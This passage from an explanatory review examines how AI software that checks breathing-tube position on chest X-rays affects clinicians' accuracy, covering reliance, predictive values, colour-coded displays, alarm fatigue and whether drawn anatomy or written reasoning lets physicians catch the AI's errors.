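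Among the specialties, only the intensive care readers improved by a statistically significant amount, 6.9 percentage points. They are the clinicians most likely to use such software, but there were only three of them, and Novak and colleagues warn against generalising from so few. The results by seniority also need caution. Middle-grade doctors improved significantly, from 75.4% to 79.8%. Junior doctors' accuracy rose slightly more, from 75.0% to 79.7%, but their results were less certain, so the improvement was not statistically significant.

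The overlay did not save time. Readers took an average of 35.7 seconds per film without it and 36.0 seconds with it, which fits the low productivity rating at UCLA. The display supplied the distance, so readers who merely copied it might have finished sooner. The unchanged time could mean that readers used the overlay to check their own work, or only that the study required them to measure every film in both rounds.

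### What the averages conceal

On average, readers classified about 294 of the 399 films correctly without AI and 309 with it. The net gain of 15 could be 15 corrections and no new mistakes, or 40 corrections and 25 new mistakes. Novak and colleagues do not report separate results for films where the displayed distance was right and films where it was wrong, so their figures cannot show how often readers over-relied on the AI.

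The readers' confidence ratings provide limited evidence. With the overlay, readers more often described themselves as "certain" or highly confident when they were right. But they also did so slightly more often when they wrongly called a well-placed tube misplaced, whereas better-calibrated readers would have become less sure of those answers.

The explanation for this depends on the measurement readers saw. If the software displayed 2.8 cm when the radiologists had measured 3.2 cm, the overlay gave readers false support for a wrong answer. If it displayed 3.2 cm and readers still called the tube too low, seeing an AI measurement may have made them more confident without changing their minds. The ratings also measure readers' confidence in their own answers, which is related to trust in the AI but different from it.

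To balance the statistics, Novak and colleagues chose a set in which 190 of the 399 tubes (48%) were misplaced, compared with 11% at UCLA. Readers who see so many misplaced tubes may come to expect them and call borderline cases misplaced more readily. On a ward, a tendency to be confidently wrong about well-placed tubes would affect a much larger share of patients than in this experiment, and some of them could undergo a needless adjustment. The reported overall accuracy would also change with the mix of films, but calculating by how much would require the accuracy for well-placed tubes alone, which the published results do not give.

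Every reader did the unaided round first, so practice could have contributed to the gain with AI. Novak and colleagues checked whether pooled performance improved over the sequence of films and found no sign that it did. The large gain on critically high tubes also makes practice a less likely explanation, since practice would probably have helped more evenly. Having half the readers start with the AI would have tested this better.

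The readers also worked online, away from the distractions of a hospital. Novak and colleagues suggest that this raised their unaided accuracy and so reduced the apparent benefit of the AI. The quiet conditions may have hidden a harm too, because a physician with several unstable patients has less time to compare the drawn carina with the film and may accept a wrong distance that a reader at a desk would have questioned.

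GE HealthCare ran its software on the films and employs one of the paper's authors. The paper describes the analysis as independent of the funder. At UCLA, the developers evaluated their own system.

### Did readers disregard correct distances?

A reader who trusted GE's display completely could have classified every film by comparing the displayed distance with 3 and 7 cm. That reader would have been as accurate as the software, so the software's accuracy is the natural benchmark for the readers' 77.4%. Novak, Ather and colleagues (2025) compared the software with the radiologists' readings in *Performance analysis of an artificial intelligence algorithm for detection and localisation*, but the reader study does not present that comparison alongside the readers' scores.

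Results for Lunit's system give a rough idea of how large the gap might be. According to Applied Radiology's *AI Identifies Improperly Positioned Endotracheal Tube Using Chest Radiographs* (2023), it detected 72.5 to 83.7% of the tubes outside the 3 to 7 cm range in three groups of patients, and correctly passed 92.0 to 100% of the tubes inside it. On Oxford's mix of 190 misplaced and 209 well-placed tubes, those rates would give:

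lowest accuracy = (0.725 × 190 + 0.920 × 209) / 399 = 83%

highest accuracy = (0.837 × 190 + 1.000 × 209) / 399 = 92%

If GE's distances were about as good, readers would have done roughly 5 to 15 percentage points better by just applying the rule to them. That would mean that on at least 5 to 15% of all films, the average reader answered wrongly even though the displayed distance pointed to the right answer. The true share would be larger, because readers must also have been right on some films where the software was wrong.

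The results for critically high tubes support the same conclusion without relying on figures from elsewhere. The radiologists had measured these tubes at more than 8 cm, and the normal range ends at 7 cm, so the software could display a normal distance only if it was wrong by more than 1 cm. Readers who could see the displayed distance still misclassified 22.5% of these tubes. Unless the software made many errors that large, readers must often have seen a distance above 7 cm and not called the tube too high.

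Some of this is probably under-reliance. Readers had their own measurement as well as the software's, and some may have preferred their own when the two differed. But a reader can also accept the software's measurement and then apply the wrong limits. For example, a clinician used to a range of 2 to 5 cm would call a tube at 6 cm too high. The training module included five practice cases, but it is unclear from the paper whether it taught the 3 to 7 cm rule.

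Tubes close to a limit are harder to interpret. Oliver, Renou and colleagues (2023), in *Image augmentation and automated measurement of endotracheal-tube-to-carina distance on chest radiographs*, had two experienced intensive care physicians mark the same 200 films. Their tube-to-carina distances differed by an average of 0.60 cm, mostly because they marked the carina in different places. A reader who measures 2.8 cm and sees 3.1 cm on the display therefore has no obvious reason to prefer the display, even if the radiologists later agree with it.

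Novak and colleagues already have most of the data they would need to separate these explanations. They recorded each reader's unaided answer for each film, and they know which distance was displayed for the aided answer. From these, they could estimate how often readers corrected a mistake when the displayed distance was right (RAIR) and how often readers kept a correct answer when it was wrong (RSR). The four-week gap between rounds would make both estimates less reliable.

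### Other studies of tube AI

Few other researchers have measured how tube software affects clinicians' decisions. *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) included 41 studies from a literature search up to June 2026. Its tables list better clinician performance in only three: the Oxford study, Oliver and colleagues' study, and the feeding-tube experiment by Drozdov and colleagues.

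CarinaNet, a model from Oliver and colleagues, locates the tube's tip and the carina and flags tubes less than 2 cm above the carina. A clinician working alone detected 76% of these low tubes. Oliver and colleagues calculated the reported improvement to 91% by counting a tube as too low if either the clinician or the model had flagged it, without having any clinician reconsider a reading after seeing the model's output.

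Compared with the clinician alone, an either-or rule can never reduce the number of low tubes detected or the number of false alarms. Here the share of acceptable tubes correctly passed fell from 99% to 87%. CarinaNet was designed to be cautious, subtracting a margin of uncertainty from its measured distance before applying the 2 cm limit. At a confidence score of 0.5, the margin is about 0.9 cm, so the model would flag a tube measured at 2.8 cm. At a score of 0.9, the margin is about 0.3 cm, and the same tube would pass.

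The combined figures are for a hypothetical clinician who accepts every alarm and is never falsely reassured. Real clinicians could do better by dismissing some false alarms, or worse by dismissing correct alarms or dropping a correct suspicion when the model finds nothing wrong.

Drozdov and colleagues did test real decisions, by asking five junior emergency physicians whether it was safe to start feeding through a tube, with and without the AI's three probabilities. With the AI, the physicians' accuracy rose from 69% to 78%, according to the review by Wang, He and colleagues. *Radiological Confirmation of Enteral Feeding Tube Placement Before Initiating Enteral Nutrition* reports that their agreement with radiologists also rose, from 0.53 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

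These physicians saw no anatomical drawing, yet their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in Oxford. Clinicians can therefore improve without a drawing, so the Oxford gain alone does not show that the drawn anatomy caused it. The tasks, readers and software differ too much to show that probabilities work better than drawings.

A larger test is under way in Taiwan, where Tsai and colleagues plan to randomly assign 18 intensive care units to work with or without software that checks breathing and feeding tubes and looks for a collapsed lung. They plan to collect data on 10,900 patients from January 2026 to December 2027, enough to detect a fall in hospital deaths from 28% to 25%. Many deaths in intensive care are unrelated to misplaced tubes, and the researchers may switch the main outcome to something closer to the software's purpose, such as the time taken to detect misplacement.

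The software will probably give physicians plenty of wrong advice during the trial. In earlier tests at two hospitals, it scored 0.847 and 0.734 at detecting misplaced breathing tubes, where 0.5 is chance. It scored much higher, 0.991 and 0.966, at detecting tubes that had entered one lung. Physicians who learn to trust it on those dangerous cases might trust it too much on others.

The protocol does not list reliance as an outcome, but the researchers could use the design to study it. The software will also analyse films from the comparison units without showing staff the results, and the researchers will record how long staff take to reposition tubes. They could therefore identify, in both groups of units, the misplaced tubes that the software missed. If staff who saw its output took longer to move those tubes than staff who did not, that would be evidence of over-reliance in real patient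 care.

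## What a red or green verdict tells the clinician

A physician who sees a red overlay needs to know how likely the tube is to be misplaced. Wong and colleagues therefore used predictive values as their main measures: the share of alerts that were right (42% at UCLA) and the share of all-clears that were right (98%). These figures differ mostly because misplaced tubes are rare, so the same software would produce different figures in a hospital where they are more or less common.

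### From detection rates to predictive values

Two rates describe the software's performance. Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that trigger an alert, which at UCLA was 21 of 24, or 87.5%. Specificity is the share of well-placed tubes that pass, which was 161 of 190, or 84.7%. Here "Position Alert" and "Not Found" both count as red, and "Found" counts as green. If *p* is the share of all tubes that are misplaced, Bayes' rule gives the predictive values:

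share of reds that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

share of greens that are right = (specificity × (1 − *p*)) / (specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*)

At UCLA, *p* was 24/214, or 0.112:

red: (0.875 × 0.112) / (0.875 × 0.112 + 0.153 × 0.888) = 42%

green: (0.847 × 0.888) / (0.847 × 0.888 + 0.125 × 0.112) = 98%

Changing only *p* gives very different results:

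| Tubes misplaced | Reds that are right | Greens that are right | Greens for each missed tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 99.7% | 333 |
| 11% (UCLA) | 42% | 98% | 55 |
| 48% (the mix in the Oxford study) | 84% | 88% | 8 |

The share of misplaced tubes might be close to 2% if a ward ran the software on daily films of patients whose tubes staff had already checked. Of 1,000 such tubes, 20 would be misplaced, and the software would catch 17 or 18 of them. It would also raise about 150 false alerts among the 980 well-placed tubes. At the other extreme, with the mix of films that Novak and colleagues chose, one green verdict in eight would be wrong. These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they might change if, for example, more of the misplaced tubes lay close to a limit.

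Green verdicts were right more often than red ones, but that doesn't make them more informative. At UCLA, 89% of the tubes were well placed, and a green verdict raised the chance of good placement from 89% to 98%. A red verdict raised the chance of misplacement from 11% to 42%, a much larger change in percentage points. The changes in odds were similar, with red multiplying the odds of misplacement by 5.7 and green dividing them by 6.8.

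The 98% figure for green is uncertain because it rests on only 24 misplaced tubes. If the true sensitivity were 69%, the low end of the plausible range, about 1 in 23 green verdicts at UCLA would be wrong. If it were 96%, the high end, about 1 in 170 would be wrong. The share of red verdicts that are right would change less, from 36% to 44%.

Published predictive values also depend on which films the researchers count. *SimpleMind* reports that 83% of alerts were right in the developers' test on 512 films, while Wong and colleagues give 42% for the same test. The higher figure includes films with no breathing tube, on which "Not Found" is a correct but unhelpful answer. The published rates imply that these films supplied about 225 of the 265 correct alerts. The lower figure excludes them, so it is the relevant one for a physician who has just inserted a tube.

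Clinicians often get this reasoning wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked how likely a positive result is to be right often give the test's sensitivity instead, which here is 80%. Someone who made the same mistake with the UCLA software would believe a red verdict was 88% likely to be right, about twice the true figure. Von Felten and colleagues describe a proposed remedy of giving counts instead of percentages. For the UCLA software, a line beside the alert could state that 21 of the last 50 alerts were correct.

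### Tubes near the limit

The software colours a tube red if it measures the tip at 2.9 cm above the carina and green if it measures 3.1 cm. Its measurements are not precise enough to support that distinction. In Wong and colleagues' study, the AI's and the radiologist's measurements differed by a median of 0.6 cm on the 174 films that had both, which is three times the 0.2 cm between these two readings.

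A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose the AI's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and half of them are smaller than 0.6 cm. The chance of a green verdict then depends on the tip's true position:

| True distance above the carina | Chance of a green verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1% |
| 2 cm | 13% |
| 2.9 cm | 46% |
| 3.1 cm | 54% |
| 4 cm | 87% |
| 5 cm | 98% |

When a tube's position is near the limit, the colour is close to chance. The AI's real errors may be smaller than they appear, because the radiologists' measurements also vary. However, the AI tends to place the carina too low, which would turn more of the low tubes green.

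The 42% and 98% are averages over easy and difficult films. A red verdict is much more likely to be right for a tube measured at 0.5 cm than for one measured at 2.9 cm, but the colour is the same for both. UCLA's display also gives the distance, so a physician who reads it can recover most of the information missing from the colour.

### One alert for two situations

UCLA's "Position Alert" appears both for a misplaced tip and for a failure to locate the safe zone, although the chance of misplacement differs between the two. When the software can't find the carina, its result gives almost no information about the tube's depth, so the chance of misplacement should stay near the usual 11%.

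Wong and colleagues do not say how many alerts came from failed measurements, but a hypothetical split shows how using the same message for failed measurements and suspected misplacements can hide useful information. Suppose that 21 of the 43 "Position Alert" messages were correct, and that 13 of the 43 came from failed measurements, with one misplaced tube among them. The other 30 alerts would then include 20 misplaced tubes. With separate messages, the physician would see an alert that was right 67% of the time and a failure notice with an 8% chance of a misplaced tube. With a single message, the physician could only assume a 49% chance of a misplaced tube in every case.

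An attentive physician might notice that the distance is missing when the software has not found the carina. A separate message, such as "carina not found, measure by hand", would make the failure clear to everyone.

### Alarms that are often wrong

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it in four laboratory experiments with 256 people. Participants did a quality-control task with an alarm's help while working on other tasks, and the share of correct alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When half the alarms or fewer were correct and participants could not check them, most participants left many unanswered.

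Manzey and colleagues describe a common habit, probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be right. Of UCLA's 50 alerts, 21 (42%) correctly identified a misplaced tube. A physician who acted on a random 42% of the alerts would catch only about 9 of those 21 tubes, while acting on all 50 would catch all 21.

Letting participants check alarms against the underlying data sharply reduced the cry-wolf effect in these experiments, even when checking took more effort. A heavier workload changed how people used the option to check. Physicians can also check a tube alert against the film, so the UCLA software's false alarms may do less harm than those of a remote smoke detector, for example, although a heavy workload could limit that advantage.

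Some false alarms may also be worth tolerating. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on another task, and concluded that misses appear to be harmful enough to justify extra false alarms. UCLA's software had 29 false alerts and 3 misses, a ratio of almost ten to one. At the Oxford readers' pace of 36 seconds per film, rechecking all 29 would have taken about 17 minutes over 17 months. But in intensive care units that took 200 such films a day, the same rate would produce about 27 false alerts daily. Rechecking them would take only about 16 minutes a day, so the greater danger is that staff get used to dismissing red.

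### How people respond to the colours

No published experiment appears to have shown clinicians the same medical AI verdicts and varied only the colour. The nearest evidence comes from *If I Had All the Time in the World*, for which Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven Danish ophthalmologists and watched three of them at work. The software in the study looks for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It borders each photograph in green, yellow or red according to the number of lesions it detects, and outlines the lesions in black.

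When the AI marked all of a patient's photographs green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. Healthy eyes probably take less time to examine, which would explain some of the difference. But the doctors also said green made them go faster. One said the AI was not good enough for him to ignore the green images, yet he too went through them quickly when all were green. He was also unsure what determined each colour.

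Another doctor recalled that the software had marked a photograph green although it showed a large tumour. The software detects only two kinds of lesion, and tumours are not among them. Similarly, a green tube overlay concerns only the tube's position, so a film with a green overlay could still show air in the chest cavity.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* showed six members of the public a risk scale in traffic-light colours. They found the colours easy to understand, but two said without prompting that green might make people careless. Red may have the opposite effect. PsyPost's *Seeing red* describes an online experiment in which people made fewer risky choices when an unrelated headline on the page was red than when it was grey. That experiment isolated the effect of colour, but it involved neither AI nor medical images. A red overlay might make a physician more willing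 to move a tube or to measure it again, and either could count as caution.

Some users will not be able to tell red from green, since about 8% of men of northern European descent have some form of red-green colour blindness. Manzey and colleagues excluded such people from their first experiment, so its results do not show how they would respond. In *Identification of Requirements for a Postoperative Pediatric Pain Risk Communication Tool*, clinicians and families raised the same problem and worried that red would frighten people, although some clinicians valued it for attracting attention. The designers chose shades of blue. UCLA's written messages about breathing tubes avoid the problem if the physician reads them.

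A display can also leave out green. In a hospital system described in *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*, a red icon marks patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, a yellow icon marks the next 10%, and everyone else has no icon. This avoids explicit reassurance, although busy staff may read a blank space as green.

### A third colour

For breathing tubes, yellow could cover 2 to 3 cm and 7 to 8 cm, the bands between the ordinary and critical limits that Novak and colleagues used. A small measurement error near 3 cm would then change the verdict from green to yellow instead of to red.

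*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested how an intermediate colour affects people's decisions. Forty-four students monitored containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. They could not inspect the containers, but the researchers had told them how often each kind of alert was right. With only red and green, the alarm was right 43% of the time, almost the same as UCLA's. Some students had a version that split the same 68 alerts into red and yellow, and others had one with two intermediate colours.

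| Display | Alert | Share right | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and red | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| One intermediate colour | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Two intermediate colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The extra colours reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults. About 29 of the 68 alerts were real faults, and roughly 15 of those were among the yellow alerts in the version with one intermediate colour. Students couldn't tell which yellow alerts were real, so answering 12 of the 52 would find only three or four faults. With the 14 faults behind red alerts, they would find about 18, compared with about 16 when every alert was red. Unnecessary repairs would fall from about 22 to 10.

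A physician can do better than these students by measuring the film whenever the overlay is yellow. But if physicians treated yellow as a weaker green, they would overlook misplaced tubes that a red overlay might have led them to check. An extra level also doesn't always help. In experiments on cockpit traffic alerts, Colcombe found that adding one did not make up for the disruption to pilots' other tasks from an alarm set to go off too easily.

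An intermediate category can also become so broad that it is useless. Britain's traffic-light system for feverish children sorts symptoms into green, amber and red. *Accuracy of the NICE traffic light system in children* cites a Dutch study of 506 children in which red and amber together flagged every child with a serious bacterial infection, but also 99% of those without one. A red or amber result therefore did little to help the doctor distinguish between the two groups.

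### Stating how sure the AI is

Another option is to show the AI's confidence as a number or a level. In breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low stated confidence reduced clinicians' trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and slowed diagnosis. High confidence raised trust slightly. These changes in trust were appropriate only if the low-confidence answers were wrong more often; otherwise, the label led clinicians to reject good advice.

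In *Engaging with AI* (2025), when people could see the AI's confidence, they followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow some wrong advice. They saw the confidence only in a later phase of the experiment, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

The AI's stated confidence can also affect clinicians' own confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians first saw the AI's diagnoses without its confidence. Their own confidence was then almost the same whether the AI was confident (7.54 on average) or uncertain (7.47). A slight difference appeared once the display included the AI's confidence. This suggests that clinicians took some of their certainty from the software, although the display also added explanations at that stage.

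A single confidence figure from a tube checker could mislead clinicians. The software might report 95% confidence that it has found the carina but have little basis for choosing between red and green, because the tube tip is 2.9 cm above the carina, close to the cutoff. The figure would need to give the confidence in the verdict itself, and about 80% of the verdicts marked "80%" would have to be right.

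### Giving more than one possible answer

Conformal prediction turns an AI's probabilities into a set of possible answers with a chosen error rate. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (Hui, 2025) applies it to breathing tubes, feeding tubes and catheters in large veins. For each of 11 conditions, such as "breathing tube abnormal", the software lists "present", "absent", both or neither.

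The method starts with films that have known answers and were not used to train the AI. For each film, it measures how poorly the AI's probability fits the true answer. If the AI puts the probability of an abnormal tube at 80%, the misfit is 0.2 for "present" and 0.8 for "absent". For a 10% error rate, the cut-off is set so that 90% of the true answers have a misfit at or below it. For a new film, the software lists every answer whose misfit is within the cut-off.

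Suppose the cut-off is 0.6. A probability of 80% gives only "present", because the misfit for "absent" is 0.8, which is above the cut-off. A probability of 50% gives both answers a misfit of 0.5, so the software lists both. If the cut-off were 0.4, it would list neither. Either result indicates that the software cannot separate the two answers.

Hui set a stricter target for dangerous or borderline positions, where the software could leave out a true "present" at most 1% of the time. On 2,958 test films, its answer sets for these positions contained the true answer 99.29% of the time. It never confidently labelled a problem tube or catheter normal.

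It achieved this by leaving many conditions undecided. About 23% of the sets contained both answers, or two or three undecided conditions per film. A single undecided critical condition was enough to send a film for specialist review, so 90.4% of films went there. The software marked another 9.5% for immediate intervention and cleared none. Hui regards this as appropriate caution, but a display that marks nine films in ten for specialist review gives an intensive care physician little help in deciding which tube to check first.

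A more accurate AI would leave fewer films undecided. Hui's model scored 0.897 at separating the conditions (0.5 is chance), while the winner of a competition using the same collection of films scored 0.977. Hui's results describe the software's output, so they do not show whether clinicians would decide better with a set of answers than with a colour.

The guarantee also holds only on average, for films like those used to set the cut-off, and could fail at a hospital with different patients or X-ray machines. The 99% target limits how many dangerous positions the software leaves out, much as a high sensitivity would, but the share of its warnings that are right would still depend on how many tubes are misplaced.

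## Whether drawn intermediate steps expose a wrong verdict

Predictive values describe a large group of films, but a physician looking at one green overlay needs to know whether that verdict is wrong. The drawn landmarks are supposed to let the physician tell.

Suppose that the tip of a tube is 2.5 cm above the carina, which is too low under the 3 to 7 cm rule. The software finds the tip correctly but places the carina 1 cm too low. It therefore measures 3.5 cm and colours the tube green. The physician's chance of noticing depends on the display:

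- If it shows only the colour, the physician has to find the tip and the carina and measure the gap, which is the whole task.
- If it adds the distance, the physician sees a normal figure that agrees with the colour. The agreement means nothing, because both come from the same misplaced carina.
- If it also marks the carina, the physician can see that the mark lies below the point where the windpipe forks, and can measure again from the real fork.

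Something similar happened on the UCLA film where the software passed a misplaced tube. Wong and colleagues do not list a mark at the carina among the parts of the overlay, so a physician would have had to measure down from the tube's tip to find where the software had placed the carina. The radiologist's report recorded the tube as misplaced, so a specialist could catch the error. It is unknown whether the intensive care physician also caught it.

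### Conditions for a useful check

A drawing can expose a wrong verdict if the software computed the verdict from what it drew, the error is visible in the drawing, and checking the drawing is easier than doing the task unaided.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Its standard for improvement is high, since the person and the AI together must do better than either does alone. Of the 29 tasks in its table of earlier research, 24 had explanations that did not allow verification, and the team failed to meet the standard in 21 of those. The team met it in the other three, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five tasks where the explanation did allow verification, the team met the standard. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged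 for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were reviewing results that were already published.

Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which words or features had influenced the AI. Fok and Weld use two examples to show that such highlights don't always let a reader check the AI's answer. A highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may go on to call it terrible. A drawn carina is more like the sentence about Einstein, since a physician who can see the carina on the image can tell whether the AI marked it in the right place.

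Fok and Weld also consider it largely irrelevant, for a single decision, whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. This challenges the condition that the software must compute the verdict from the drawing, and for tubes they are partly right. A physician who confirms that the drawn tip and carina are both in the right place can apply the 3 to 7 cm rule and get the correct answer, regardless of how the software reached its verdict.

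The condition matters when the physician finds a mistake in the drawing. In SimpleMind, such a mistake is a direct reason to doubt the verdict. It was a poor reason to doubt the feeding-tube system that also used the original film, because that system's verdicts stayed accurate at one hospital even though it drew tube tips in the wrong place.

Even in SimpleMind, a misplaced carina mark doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. If the mark is 1 cm too low, a tube 5 cm above the carina is measured as 6 cm above it and still gets the right colour. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because the explanation is faulty, and that those who avoid this mistake still have to solve the problem from scratch. A physician who spots a misplaced mark therefore needs to measure again before overruling the verdict.

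### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path drawn through the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so the error was always visible.

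The drawn path did not measurably change how often people followed wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which had 50 squares on each side. Solving a maze of that size alone takes a long search, while following a coloured line until it hits a wall is fairly easy.

Other participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right"). These contained the same information as the line, but people over-relied on the AI as much as they did with no explanation. People can miss an error in an explanation when finding it takes too much work.

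Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but each faced only about three, so the result covers roughly 45 decisions. The result also depended on a simulated AI whose designers knew where every error was. A tube checker can't highlight a carina it has marked in the wrong place unless an internal test, such as comparing two estimates, shows that something is wrong.

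Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. A physician has much stronger reasons to be right about a breathing tube, but when other patients are waiting, checking delays their care.

The case for drawing the carina is weaker than the case for drawing a path through a maze, because a carina that is hard to find on a chest X-ray is usually hard to check as well. A large maze is hard to solve, but a line through a wall is still easy to see. Physicians can find a clearly visible carina almost as quickly without the mark, much as people could solve the small mazes alone. When wires cover the carina, physicians have nothing clear to compare the mark with. Drawing the carina should therefore help most when it is visible but takes some searching to find.

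### When wires hide the carina

At UCLA, most of the software's errors in locating the carina occurred when other devices obscured it, so they tended to be on the films that are hardest to check.

Physicians also struggle to locate the carina. Oliver and colleagues compared two physicians' marks, which differed by an average of 0.18 cm on the tube's tip and 0.58 cm on the carina. When one of the physicians marked the films again ten days later, the new carina marks were an average of 0.48 cm from the old ones. A carina drawn 1 cm too low is therefore off by less than twice the average difference between the two experienced physicians. In a separate collection of films from the researchers' own intensive care unit, physicians rated the carina as hardly visible on 15.6% and called only 12.9% acceptable in quality.

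Fok and Weld draw on older research into how groups recognise a correct answer. One condition for recognising it is that people have enough information to reach the solution. A film that doesn't show the fork doesn't meet this condition, and marks drawn on it can't supply the missing information.

This objection weakens the argument for drawing the carina but doesn't refute it. The UCLA radiologists noticed misplaced carinas even on films where devices got in the way, so specialists could evidently still see or infer where the carina was. But they specialised in acute care imaging, and an intensive care physician at the bedside may not do as well.

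When a physician can't check the mark, following the software may still be sensible. Fok and Weld distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by what a person could reasonably expect. If the software locates hidden carinas better than the physician does, accepting its verdict is the more reasonable choice, even on a film where it turns out to be wrong. Under RSR, that film would count as over-reliance if the physician's first reading had been correct.

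It is unclear whether software is better at finding hidden carinas. CarinaNet's marks were on average 0.49 cm from the physicians' marks on films where the carina was hardly visible, and 0.54 cm on films of acceptable quality. This suggests that poor visibility did not make it less accurate. But the model had trained on most of these films, and the physicians' marks are least certain where the carina is hardest to see.

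The model's confidence could help physicians decide which drawings to check. On 200 films from an American database, the model's average error in locating the carina was 0.61 cm. It was 0.28 cm on the 101 films where confidence was above 0.5, which implies about 0.95 cm on the other 99. A display could draw a low-confidence carina with a dashed line to direct physicians to the marks most likely to be wrong, though many of those would presumably also be the hardest to judge.

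### Written reasoning from a language model

A language model can put its intermediate steps into words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps radiologists. In the study, 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words.

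The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from an early 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities with a short reason for each. The third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

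| Advice shown | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

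The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues report cases with sound and faulty explanations separately. The model's step-by-step explanation was faulty whenever its diagnosis was wrong, so that cell has a single figure.

Reasoning produced the largest gain and the only statistically significant one. Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped radiologists recognise when the model was wrong, but their results support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a brief diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses no less often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). Some may have recognised the diagnosis themselves and paid little attention to the steps.

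Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because the model was right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it answered briefly. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. After they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists' odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a brief diagnosis. When they compared only cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning and 89.6% with a brief diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. Scores that high suggest that the model was right on nearly all of these cases, so they are weak evidence of how well radiologists catch its errors.

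The model alone was also more accurate than any of the radiologist groups, so none of the three displays met Fok and Weld's standard.

The reasoning may have taken too much work to check. It averaged 189 words and described the patient's history and the scan findings. To verify a statement about a mass behind the eye, a radiologist has to examine the scan, which is much of the work of making the diagnosis. In this respect the text is more like the written maze directions than the drawn path. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

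The poor result for the list is more surprising. Fok and Weld had predicted that people choosing the nearest of three maze exits would be helped by seeing the shortest route to each, but not by seeing only the AI's chosen route. A list of five diagnoses allows a similar comparison, yet radiologists often accepted the AI's first choice when it was wrong. One difference is that anyone can compare the lengths of three routes, whereas a short reason beside each diagnosis doesn't establish which is correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five also looks complete, which discourages people from considering a sixth.

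### Coloured anatomy on ultrasound

Ultrasound overlays are a closer parallel to the drawn carina. An anaesthetist can numb part of the body by injecting local anaesthetic near a nerve while watching the needle on an ultrasound screen. ScanNav, made by the Welsh company Intelligent Ultrasound, colours the anatomy on a second screen as the anaesthetist scans. In one view, the artery is red, the nerves are yellow and the lining of the lung is purple. The colours identify structures but don't indicate a verdict, and the software doesn't recommend where to put the needle.

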